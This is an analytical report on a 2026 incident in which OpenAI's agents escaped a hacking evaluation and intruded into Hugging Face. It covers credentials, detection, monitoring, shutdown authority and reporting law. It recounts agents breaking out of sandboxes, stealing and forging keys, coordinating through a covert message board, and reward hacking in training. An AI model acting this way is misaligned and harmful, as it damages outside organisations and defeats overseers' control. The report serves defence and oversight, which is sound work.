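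A developer's own unreleased weights need stricter storage than a public model, because an agent could steal or replace them. The sandbox doesn't need access to these weights, since the model under test usually runs on servers outside the sandbox. The store should accept connections only from the systems that train and run models, and those that run them should have read-only access.

After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected research models to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began replacing their encryption keys. By July 23 it had reportedly shut down everything that used this family of models, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more version that had been receiving little traffic. Before an incident happens, developers therefore need a list of where every copy of a model is, or they may miss some when they try to lock them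 down.

Encryption can limit what an intruder gains from a copied file. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes how a developer can let customers run a confidential model on their own machines. A serving system gets access to the weights only if it proves that it is running approved software. A developer could use the same arrangement internally, so that an agent in control of an ordinary research machine could copy only encrypted weights. This would not help if the agent took over the approved serving system while the model was running.

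Benchmark answers need similar protection because an agent under test has a reason to look for them. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare the outputs. It found a way to write files to the environment that held the hidden copy, gained access to the copy and submitted its contents as the answer. The training process rewarded it for doing so.

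The hidden library should have been on a separate machine that only accepted inputs and returned outputs. For most tests, the agent does not need even that much contact with the answers. The controlling program can collect the agent's submission at the end and send it to a grader on another machine, which then loads the answers.

Some tests can work without a fixed answer. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers can place a new random flag on the target machine for each run, so an agent that finds a flag from an earlier run on a hub gains nothing. Random flags would also have kept OpenAI's agents from working out ExploitGym's flags from its public code. Stored solutions that show how to carry out the attack still need a private store, because random flags don't protect them.

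A restricted dataset on a public hub is not private enough. On May 26, agents at OpenAI found two benchmark datasets on Hugging Face whose owners required visitors to request access, and the agents submitted requests. The private CyberGym file that agents took in July was also on Hugging Face. A tester can keep its own copy of the answers offline but cannot control the copies held by the benchmark's makers and other testers. Once an agent has obtained a set of answers, testers should assume that later runs may have them too and replace the affected tasks.

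## How should credentials be limited so that one theft does not open another organisation?

Stolen credentials stay useful until somebody replaces them. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells credential management, divides the Hugging Face intrusion into twelve steps. It calls ten of them "reads", although several were logins with keys the agents had already taken. In the other two, the agents made new tokens from material they had read. They never had to guess a password or defeat a login check inside Hugging Face.

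Four kinds of credential did most of the damage at the two companies.

| Credential | Weakness | Control |
|---|---|---|
| An Artifactory credential that many OpenAI runs shared | Nobody could tell the runs apart or cut off just one | A separate identity for each run |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset | Anyone who found the tokens could write to their owners' accounts | Narrow permissions, short lifetimes and automatic revocation |
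| Production secrets on Hugging Face's dataset workers | Programs that opened strangers' files held keys to other systems | Workers with no standing secrets |
| The key that signed Artifactory's tokens | Its holder could make a valid token for any user | Signing in hardware, with separate keys for evaluation and production |

### An identity for each run

If responders had cancelled OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential to stop one agent, every other run would have lost access to packages. The credential also helped agents become administrators on June 26. OpenAI says the attack on Artifactory's token renewal began when an agent used the shared credential to obtain a genuine renewal token. A non-renewable credential would have prevented that step.

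Hugging Face made a similar mistake with the tool that manages access to its clusters. Delinea quotes the company's admission that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". By that account, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI and Hugging Face agree that one credential opened a path to many clusters, but they disagree about how much the agents could have changed. OpenAI describes the access as read-only and mentions one cluster.

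The alternative is workload identity, in which the platform that starts a program vouches for it. For an evaluation, it could work like this:

1. The system that starts the run signs a short statement with the run's number, its environment, the service it may contact and an expiry time a few minutes away.
2. The run presents the statement to that service, for example a package store.
3. The store checks the signature, the expiry time and that the statement is meant for it.
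4. The store applies a rule, such as "evaluation runs may read packages", and allows nothing else.

The sandbox then holds no lasting secret, which matters more with agents than with ordinary programs. An agent may print a machine's settings while fixing a problem, which copies any key among them into the model's input and the session's logs (Allam, 2026, *How OIDC workload identity works*).

Cloud companies and software registries already support such identities. Trigger.dev, a platform for running background tasks, issues tokens that expire after five minutes and contain the customer's organisation, project and environment. Arderne (2026) explains in *Workload identity (OIDC)* that production and test environments can therefore have different permissions, and that an administrator can withdraw access by changing a rule instead of replacing a key. InfoQ's *Eliminating Long-Lived Credentials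 in GCP with Workload Identity Federation* describes using the method across more than 120 Google Cloud projects, so it can work in a large company.

Giving each run its own identity doesn't limit access if the store's rule accepts any statement from the platform, whatever run or environment it names. Every run then has the same access. An agent can also use its own run's identity for anything the rule permits. If OpenAI had given each run its own identity but let them all write to Artifactory, agents could still have left notes there, but responders would have known which runs wrote them and could have cut those runs off.

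### Tokens for one repository and one action

Agents at OpenAI were using other people's leaked tokens by May 13, when one used a publicly exposed Hugging Face token to look for a file its task required. The agent that found the 14 tokens in July posted them on the message board for other runs to use.

An evaluation that loads one model needs only a token that can read that model's repository. If all 14 tokens had been limited this way, the agents could not have used them to upload the malicious datasets. But the agents might have registered their own account instead, since Hugging Face is open to the public. Narrow tokens would therefore have protected the tokens' owners more reliably than they would have protected Hugging Face.

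Secure Blink reports that the 2024 breach of Spaces pushed Hugging Face towards tokens with finer permissions. A hub that offers narrow tokens still has to get its users to replace their broad ones, or cancel the broad ones itself. According to Allam, npm has done the latter, revoking all its older "classic" tokens since late 2025.

A service can also restrict where a token works. At Hugging Face, temporary credentials for the company's own machines worked from two outside hosting providers, and the agents used one VPN key to enrol devices 181 times. Delinea says Hugging Face has promised tighter checks on which network a request comes from. An agent could still get past these checks by sending its requests through a compromised worker, but it would have to keep control of that worker and would lose access when responders shut it down.

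### How many tokens leak

In November 2023, the security company Lasso searched public code for Hugging Face tokens. It found 1,681, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and VMware, according to TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models*. Some of the tokens gave write access to repositories whose models had millions of downloads, so a thief could have altered those models for everyone who used them.

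Lasso also found that one type of token still worked after Hugging Face had announced its retirement. Security Boulevard's *Exposed Hugging Face APIs Opened AI Models to Cyberattacks* (2023) reports that Hugging Face had blocked these tokens in its Python library, and that they no longer gave write access. But some still gave read access, and Lasso used one to download private models from Microsoft's account. A thief doesn't have to use that library, so the hub's servers must reject retired tokens. Hugging Face fixed the fault after Lasso reported it.

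The latest count covers many more kinds of credential. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face by Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked secrets. It found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. They included:

- 237 Hugging Face tokens that could write and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation,
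- 349 GitHub tokens, of which 223 could write to every repository their owner could change,
- 318 tokens that could publish container images on Docker Hub,
- and 8,557 keys to Google Cloud projects.

The two studies searched different places for different things, so the drop from 1,681 Hugging Face tokens to 237 isn't evidence that people have become more careful. Many of the credentials in the newer count also protect little, since most of the databases they open seem to belong to tutorials and side projects. Tokens that can publish software are a greater danger to other organisations because one may be enough to reach all of that software's users.

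Truffle found no working tokens for npm or PyPI. The mass revocation at npm may explain part of that result.

### Automatic revocation by hubs

CloudTweaks (2023) quotes Lasso's recommendation that Hugging Face constantly scan for exposed tokens, then revoke them or notify their owners. Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023) notes that GitHub already had a secret-scanning feature. Almost three years later, agents found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Any scanning the company did by then had missed these tokens and the 237 that Truffle found.

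Because a hub issues its own tokens, it can check exactly whether a string in an uploaded file is a live one, without the false alarms that scanners for malicious models produce. It can also cancel the token at once. Cancelling may break the owner's programs, but anyone on the internet could already use that token, and a write token endangers everyone who downloads from the account.

Notifying the owner is gentler but much less reliable. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets the security company GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. As the title suggests, owners often don't know which of their systems depend on a key, so they put off replacing it.

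Only cancelling a leaked key makes it harmless, because copies may survive after the file is deleted. Somebody pasted an Amazon key belonging to a Brazilian lending company into a chatbot, and the conversation ended up in a public dataset. Truffle found about 18 copies of that dataset. A hub can't cancel another company's key, so it needs arrangements to report such keys to the companies that issued them. Truffle shared its findings with Hugging Face before publishing them, and Hugging Face's chief technology officer extended Truffle's tool to scan the hub's storage buckets.

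### A year or 15 minutes

On July 9, 2026, agents got the rebuilt Artifactory to issue them tokens without logging in. The tokens' limited permissions helped, since the agents' next attempts to become administrators failed. But the tokens would have worked for a year unless somebody cancelled them, whereas Amazon's temporary cloud credentials can expire after as little as 15 minutes.

| | Valid for a year | Valid for 15 minutes |
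|---|---|---|
| Average time left, if a thief takes it at a random moment | About six months | 7.5 minutes |
| A copy that somebody finds in a dataset a month later | Very probably works | Useless |
| A thief who still controls the machine | Keeps access | Can collect new tokens |
| After responders remove the thief from the machine | Works until somebody cancels it | Stops within 15 minutes |
| A 34-hour evaluation | Needs no renewal | Needs about 136 renewals |
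| The issuing service fails for an hour | The run continues | The run loses access |

A short lifetime is most useful for credentials that leak and sit exposed until someone finds them, like the 14 user tokens. It also helps when attackers use a credential long after stealing it. The agents first read a database password from a Hugging Face worker early on July 11 and used it to log in more than 15 hours later. They took the VPN key that evening and were still enrolling devices with it almost 27 hours later.

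Short token lifetimes protect much less against an agent that can steal the next token as easily as the last. After the first worker disclosed its secrets, agents took 26 minutes to post them on the message board. A token valid for 15 minutes would have expired by then, but agents in other runs repeated the attack and could have obtained a new one each time.

A short-lived credential can still lead to longer access in two ways. First, it can be used to obtain a more powerful credential. The agents used one of Hugging Face's clusters to issue themselves tokens that lasted 24 hours and had more rights than the worker they came from. No token should allow its holder to obtain another that expires later or has wider permissions. Second, it can be used to set up access that remains after it expires. A VPN key that expires after 15 minutes can still enrol a device that stays on the network for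 months, unless the enrolment expires too.

For evaluations, 15 minutes seems a sensible default lifetime for any token that can write or reach another organisation. A token that can only read a frozen set of public packages can safely last for the whole run, so that a long test does not stop because the service that issues tokens has failed.

### Workers without standing secrets

A standing secret is one that a machine always holds, whether or not its current job needs it. Hugging Face's dataset workers had cloud keys and the database password in their environment variables, which are settings that any program on the worker could read. The password never expired, and the agents used it to log in to an internal database six minutes after gaining root access to a machine. They read the database but did not change it.

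Agents found 136 keys in one secret object, including the VPN key and the credential shared across clusters. In Hugging Face's view, everything else that happened that day and the next followed from this one read. If each service had held only the keys it needed, the agents would have had to repeat the theft many times, and each attempt could have failed.

Workers that only open files do not need keys, but programs that must contact other systems are harder to protect. Tailscale, which supplies Hugging Face's VPN software, suggests two methods. A vault can keep the permanent key and issue short-lived credentials made from it. Alternatively, the program can send its requests through a proxy that adds the credential, so the program never holds it.

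Tailscale says its own proxy product would have prevented the theft of the 136 keys. The proxy probably would have kept the agents from copying them, but a compromised program can still send any request the proxy allows. The proxy therefore has to restrict requests as well as hide keys. It also becomes a valuable target, as Artifactory was, so evaluation and production should not share one. Tailscale admits that vaults take a lot of work to set up and that people tend to avoid it.

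Hugging Face has since made some of these changes. According to Delinea, it has blocked containers on all its clusters from using the metadata service. It has also moved programs that still used stored keys to workload identity.

### Keys that make other keys

A service that issues tokens signs each one with a private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who has the private key can make a token for any user, with any permissions the system recognises. A token forged this way has the same form as a genuine one, so other services cannot detect the forgery by checking the token alone.

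Agents stole signing keys from both companies. Delinea says the agents were seen using tokens forged with Hugging Face's key only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used one to download the private CyberGym file from a user's account. OpenAI had the agents' own records, so its version is probably right.

Evaluation and production need different signing keys, and production systems must reject tokens signed with the evaluation key. An agent that steals the evaluation key can then make itself an administrator only in the evaluation environment, where it was already running. Each service should also store only the keys it needs. A cluster that opens uploaded files may need the public key to check tokens, but it does not need to store the private key that signs them.

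A hardware security module stores a signing key and signs tokens on request without ever revealing the key. If Artifactory's key had been in one, the agents that stole it on July 13 could still have requested administrator tokens while they controlled the server. But they could not have taken the key or left it for other agents, and the module could have recorded each token it signed.

Hardware can also tie a credential to one machine. Tailscale's software can store a device's key in a security chip so that nobody can copy it elsewhere, but the company turned this off by default on Linux and Windows because some users' chips caused problems. A developer that controls its own machines can test their chips and turn the protection on.

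### Revoking everything a stolen key could create

On July 19, agents found an encrypted signing key in Artifactory's cache, where earlier agents had also left the material for decrypting it and code for forging tokens. Anyone could read those parts of the cache without logging in. OpenAI points out that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could make new credentials at any time.

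Agents had copied a signing key to an outside site, and only replacing that key would have made it useless everywhere. Cancelling the administrator token from July 13, deleting the agents' accounts and emptying the cache would still have left the copied key valid.

The 956 secrets that agents read that day included Artifactory's master keys, so a rebuilt server would still have been at risk if OpenAI had reused those keys. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

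Responders therefore have to trace what each stolen credential could have produced:

1. Replace any signing key the thief could have read, and make every service reject the old one.
2. Disable the accounts, tokens, plugins and enrolled devices that the thief could have created.
3. Replace every secret that those accounts and devices could read, even if the logs show no sign that anyone read it.
4. Repeat these steps for each of those secrets until no new ones turn up.

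The search should begin at the earliest possible date of the theft rather than the date someone noticed it. If responders cannot establish that date from the logs, they have to search from when the key was created.

Hugging Face took the broadest approach, replacing all the credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilding a core cluster from scratch. Delinea, which sells credentials with narrow permissions and short lives, argues that such credentials would have made much of this work unnecessary. The argument is sound, because responders can ignore a token that expired before the intrusion.

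OpenAI did not learn of the July 13 theft until after the July 19 alert, so better revocation procedures alone would not have disabled the stolen key before then. Replacing the signing key automatically every day would have made the copy in the cache useless by July 19, even though nobody had noticed the theft. The agents might have stolen the new key through the same flaw, but they would have had to attack the server again instead of reading the key from the cache.

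## How is a breach across organisations detected, stopped and reported?

Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13, 2026, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI took another week to discover that they were its own, although some of its staff had seen agents breaking out of their restrictions since May.

### What each company knew, and when

| Date (UTC) | Company | What it saw or did |
|---|---|---|
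| Late May | OpenAI | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | OpenAI | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network. On-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run behind it need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI | Responders opened a security incident after Artifactory failed |
| July 7 | OpenAI | Hacking tests resumed |
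| July 13 | Hugging Face | The security team cut network access. The last action it recovered was at 14:14 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | It disclosed the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data |
| July 19 | OpenAI | A monitoring tool reported unusual use of Artifactory's identities |
| July 20 | Both | They found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials |
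| July 21 | OpenAI | It publicly attributed the intrusion to its models |

The responders on June 27 already knew that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. The responders' findings apparently never reached the leaders who handled the outage eight days later.

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary, published the same day in August, that they "should have". No outsider has published a review of the June decision. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

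Hugging Face says it detected the attack by using a language model to sort security alerts and by correlating several signals. However, according to noze's summary of the later timeline, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or put them together in time. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. Almost 58 hours passed between the first worker leaking its secrets and the agents' last recorded action, and most of that time fell on a weekend.

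The two companies connected their investigations by chance. While cleaning up after the July 19 alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files that agents had stored on an outside platform, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. If Hugging Face had that evidence by July 17, the companies could have made the connection three days earlier, but OpenAI was then asking only about its own data.

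The sources disagree about some of these dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, relied on a talk that OpenAI gave in August and dates the customer enquiry to July 16. The technical report dates it to "the next day", July 17, and is probably right because it explicitly separates the two events. OpenAI's summary lists the rebuilt Artifactory under July 8, but the technical report has it online early on July 6. The later date would wrongly imply that agents defeated the new server at once, when it had held for almost two days.

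Forlini writes that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, which is correct if one counts from July 13. The delay was 12 days if counted from the agents' escape on July 8, and 55 days from their first unauthorised internet access, through Artifactory, on May 26.

### Five and a half hours on July 19

The alert that eventually led OpenAI to discover what was happening came at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read the 956 stored secrets, gained root access on the machine running Artifactory and created a new administrator account. Much of the day's damage therefore came after OpenAI's tools had flagged a problem. Better detection would have been of limited use unless OpenAI could also stop the runs faster.

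### Records and alarms that would have helped

OpenAI had listed poor attribution of a model's network actions as a risk its controls should address. But many runs shared one credential and one proxy, and outside services could see only the proxy. For each outbound request, a useful log would record the run that caused it, the destination, the time and the amount of data. The platform has to supply the run's number, since an agent could falsify anything it supplied. The log should also be on a server that neither the runs nor the proxy can change, because agents had administrator control of Artifactory.

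With such a log, a responder who read Hugging Face's disclosure on July 16 could have searched for every run that had recently contacted Hugging Face. Agents had been trying to fetch files from Hugging Face through Artifactory since July 8. The log would have shown which runs to investigate, though not the whole attack, most of which came from the container on Modal.

An alert on writes to the package store would have come sooner. A run that only installs packages doesn't need to write there, so such an alert should produce few false alarms. The agents' first known file in Artifactory appeared 36 days before they used the server to reach the internet. After the rebuild, they created their first message directory about 60 hours before a Hugging Face worker exposed its secrets.

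OpenAI's preferred remedy is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads an agent's written reasoning and actions and reports signs of trouble. Before the incident, this monitoring covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. An alert on writes also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on what an agent puts in its reasoning.

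A decoy credential looks genuine but gives no access, and any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Agents in July often checked that credentials worked before sharing them, so a decoy among the 136 keys at Hugging Face or the 956 secrets at OpenAI would probably have exposed them quickly. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires", which may include such decoys. Testers should place decoys outside the exercise, for example on the proxy or the host machine, because an agent in a hacking test could reasonably assume that a key inside its target is part of the task.

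Finally, each organisation needs a security contact that leads directly to its investigators. Many websites publish theirs in a file called security.txt. Willison noticed that by September Hugging Face's file also included a message to AI agents, saying that CyberGym was publicly available and that there was "no need to hack us". Investigators at different organisations can compare stolen credentials without revealing them by exchanging content digests. Matching digests show that both sides have the same token, and nobody can work out a token from its digest because tokens are long random strings.

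### Authority to stop a kind of test

On June 27, responders needed to stop every evaluation that used ExploitGym, or every run that could reach Artifactory, because stopping a single run would have left agents in other runs able to read the same notes. By July 20 OpenAI had blocked the benchmark from starting anywhere and removed it from its list of evaluations. It is now developing tools that can stop runs by type of workload, agent or task.

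Someone also needs the authority to use those tools. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a post-mortem of the Hugging Face intrusion that recommends giving each agent a named human owner and having managers grant shutdown authority in advance. The writer of the SANS piece co-wrote the post-mortem and tells readers to discount the praise for that reason, but the recommendation fits what happened in June. The decision to shut down a test should not need the agreement of the researchers waiting for its results. If the alarm is false, the company loses some computing time and can restart the test.

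OpenAI's August documents set these rules and deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Notify security and research staff after a monitor finds concerning activity | 30 minutes | A goal |
| Pause the activity unless responders can show that a severe alert is false | 30 minutes from the page | Expected of responders |
| Stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers | "A short period of time" | In development |
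| Escalate attempts to cross boundaries or coordinate between runs | Depends on severity | In development |
| Notify outside parties that the activity affected | None given | The protocol will say who decides |

On June 27 the staff wanted a reason to stop the run, but the new rule on pausing would have required them to justify continuing it. If the rule had applied on July 19 and somebody had paged the responders at once, they would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the secrets.

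However, OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring, which it now requires for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The alerts of June 27 and July 19 both came from a conventional cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI does not say whether the same deadline covers alerts from such tools.

The most serious omission is a deadline for telling outsiders. A company that finds its agents in another organisation's systems has good reasons to investigate first, but also strong incentives to delay. The victim's stolen keys still work during that time, so a first notice within a day, even if incomplete, would let the victim start replacing them.

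### Victims who notice nothing

Hugging Face had people and tools looking for intruders, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. Such victims depend on the developer to discover the breach and tell them. Anthropic did not discover its January intrusion until August.

Finding every victim is slow, even when a company searches hard. By July 28, OpenAI had found that its agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and for a few more accounts in other evaluations. It said it was notifying the owners of the services. Service owners are easier to reach than individual users, but they then have to warn the people whose credentials leaked.

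A useful notice lists the times of the activity, the network addresses it came from, the accounts and credentials involved, and the files that agents read or changed, so that the victim can search for them. It should also name an investigator who will answer questions. A small company may keep its logs for only a few weeks, so it may be unable to check a notice that arrives months later.

### When hosted models refuse to help

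Hugging Face wanted language models to do much of the work of analysing more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but says the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The disclosure did not name the models, but both noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

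Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Z.ai, a company in Beijing, had released it about a month earlier, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, where it helped reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days and decoded data that ordinary searches had missed. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets involved, so without this work Hugging Face could have left stolen keys in use.

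Keeping the analysis in-house also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the logs, which contained working credentials and details of its systems, to an outside provider during the breach.

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted defenders more freedom to use its models for security work. This addresses the cause of the refusals, because a provider that knows who is asking does not have to guess their intent from the content of a request. But Hugging Face joined after the attack, and a company in the middle of an incident cannot wait for vetting. The programme also does not affect refusals by Anthropic's models. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run on their own machines and test it before an incident. It says it does not oppose safeguards on hosted models.

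Analysing an agent's records is also harder than analysing a person's, because agents make things up. According to the post-mortem that SANS describes, an agent can unintentionally produce large amounts of false evidence, so responders should rebuild systems from copies known to be clean rather than try to reconstruct an attack that may partly be a hallucination. When responders list which keys to replace, they can treat an agent's claim to have stolen a key as a reason to replace it, but they can't assume a key is safe because the agent didn't mention it.

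### Who has to report, and to whom

Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did, but several laws impose narrower reporting duties. The table gives their main terms as adopted.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
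| EU AI Act, with its 2025 code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, which under the code includes a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days for such a breach | The EU's AI Office |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority |
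| California's data breach law, as amended from 2026 | The business that owns the data | Theft of certain kinds of unencrypted personal information | 30 days | The residents affected |

SB 53 fits the July incident poorly. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the automated graders, but the company found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the law applied. If it did, the 15 days for reporting the incident would have run from about July 20 to August 4.

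The EU's rules come closer to requiring a report. The AI Act requires one "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline. The five days start when the company learns that its model was involved, so the report would have been due around July 25. But the Act's duties apply to models on the market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never put on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the intrusion, was a commercial model, so its involvement may bring the intrusion under the Act. OpenAI's technical report does not mention notifying any regulator.

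Data breach laws place the duty to report on whoever was responsible for the exposed data. In the July breach, this was mainly Hugging Face, the victim. Its duties depended on whether the datasets and search records that agents read contained personal information, which is unclear from the published accounts.

None of these texts clearly obliges a developer to tell an organisation that the developer's agent has broken into its systems. Under SB 53 and the EU code, reports go to public authorities, and breach laws are written as if the victim already knows. The organisations that did not notice Claude breaking in needed the developer to tell them. A short rule could fill this gap by requiring developers to tell an organisation within a day or two if they have good reason to believe their agent entered its systems. Contracts with outside evaluators could require this now.

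### Whether anyone broke the law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In August, the security expert Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under it, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released as an experiment in 1988. The worm spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers, and Morris became the first person a jury convicted under the Act.

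The difference is probably intent. The appeal court held that prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to gain unauthorised access, but not that he meant to do damage. He had written the worm to get into other people's computers. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack only the machines in the test. A reader of Schneier's blog replied that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the Act was not written for. The Act's main offences for breaking into a computer do require intentional access, and recklessness matters only to the damage that follows.

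Lawyers have mostly described the problem without resolving it. Alston & Bird (2026) advised that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex for an AI agent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether the Act could apply to a company in that position, and ask the same about Anthropic's incidents. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm online should be an offence.

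The case against OpenAI is stronger if it could have foreseen the attack. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the paper that introduced ExploitGym, published on May 11 with authors from OpenAI. In that paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 through vulnerabilities it was not supposed to use. This is modest evidence, since finding a different way into the assigned target is very different from attacking another company. It is more damaging that OpenAI resumed hacking tests on the same layout two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server with internet access.

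That history could support a civil claim for negligence, which does not require intent. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused it a loss. The agents' instructions would also be relevant, because they would show whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay within the test, but Forlini notes that OpenAI left the prompt out of its report. Hugging Face has so far cooperated with OpenAI, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI in July.

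### What officials have done

State governments have taken the lead, mostly through consumer protection laws. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Later that month, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. He is examining whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight violated the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware followed with an investigative subpoena, reported on November 2 (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Delaware has unusual influence over OpenAI because it approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year earlier.

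California went furthest and sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair and unlawful business practices, both for failing to stop its agents and for deceiving the public about this and similar incidents. Such a case concerns what the company did and told people, so the state may not have to prove that anyone intended to hack Hugging Face.

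The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The figure could include many minor cases, and OpenAI had said in July that it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Without a legal definition of a reportable loss of control, neither the state nor the public can easily tell how many of the incidents were serious.

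## How much isolation is enough, and what does it cost?

After the 2026 incidents, developers have to decide how much to spend on stronger isolation and how much on training models to stay within their tasks. The right balance depends partly on why the incidents happened, and people who have read the same documents disagree about that.

### Three explanations of the July breach

The security engineer Marius Horatau blames the incident on bad design in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026). Engineers have dealt with sandbox escapes for more than 30 years. Web browsers run code from every site a person visits, so their designers assume that some of it will break out, and they limit what it could do next. OpenAI took models trained to find and exploit flaws and connected them all to one server with internet access. Horatau thinks most of what OpenAI presents as the models' capability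 came from the combination of the models and a weak environment. For example, the agents' message board required only a shared password and permission to write.

OpenAI accepts that its security failed but says its models misbehaved too. Its summary lists four patterns: agents cheated to get higher scores (reward hacking), kept trying seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. One agent paused before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face because it had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

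OpenAI's best evidence comes from training, where its reviews found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one run went on. In one task, an agent had to set a particular update time for a post on a locally hosted social media site, but the site had no way to do this. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded it for this. Stronger isolation could have limited what the agent could reach, but training would still have taught it that breaking in works.

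OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, thinks OpenAI is treating a deep problem as an ordinary one. In July he argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards "will not be enough" as models improve. He wrote that developers also have to fix the training that produces this behaviour, and that they do not know how.

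Mowshowitz has since argued that the combination was no coincidence, because developers train models to persist (which is useful), any large set of tasks will contain some impossible ones, and agents will increasingly work together. A safety plan therefore has to still work when ordinary mistakes happen. He also worries that penalising each kind of cheating could teach models to cheat only when they expect to get away with it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the hack should be a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously".

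### Known practices, unknown flaws and unsolved tasks

Horatau's explanation fits the route out of OpenAI's network well. The agents exploited several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which was possible only because their sandboxes could contact a live server. If the sandboxes had used frozen package snapshots and had no access to the web cache, neither of the agents' known routes to the internet would have existed.

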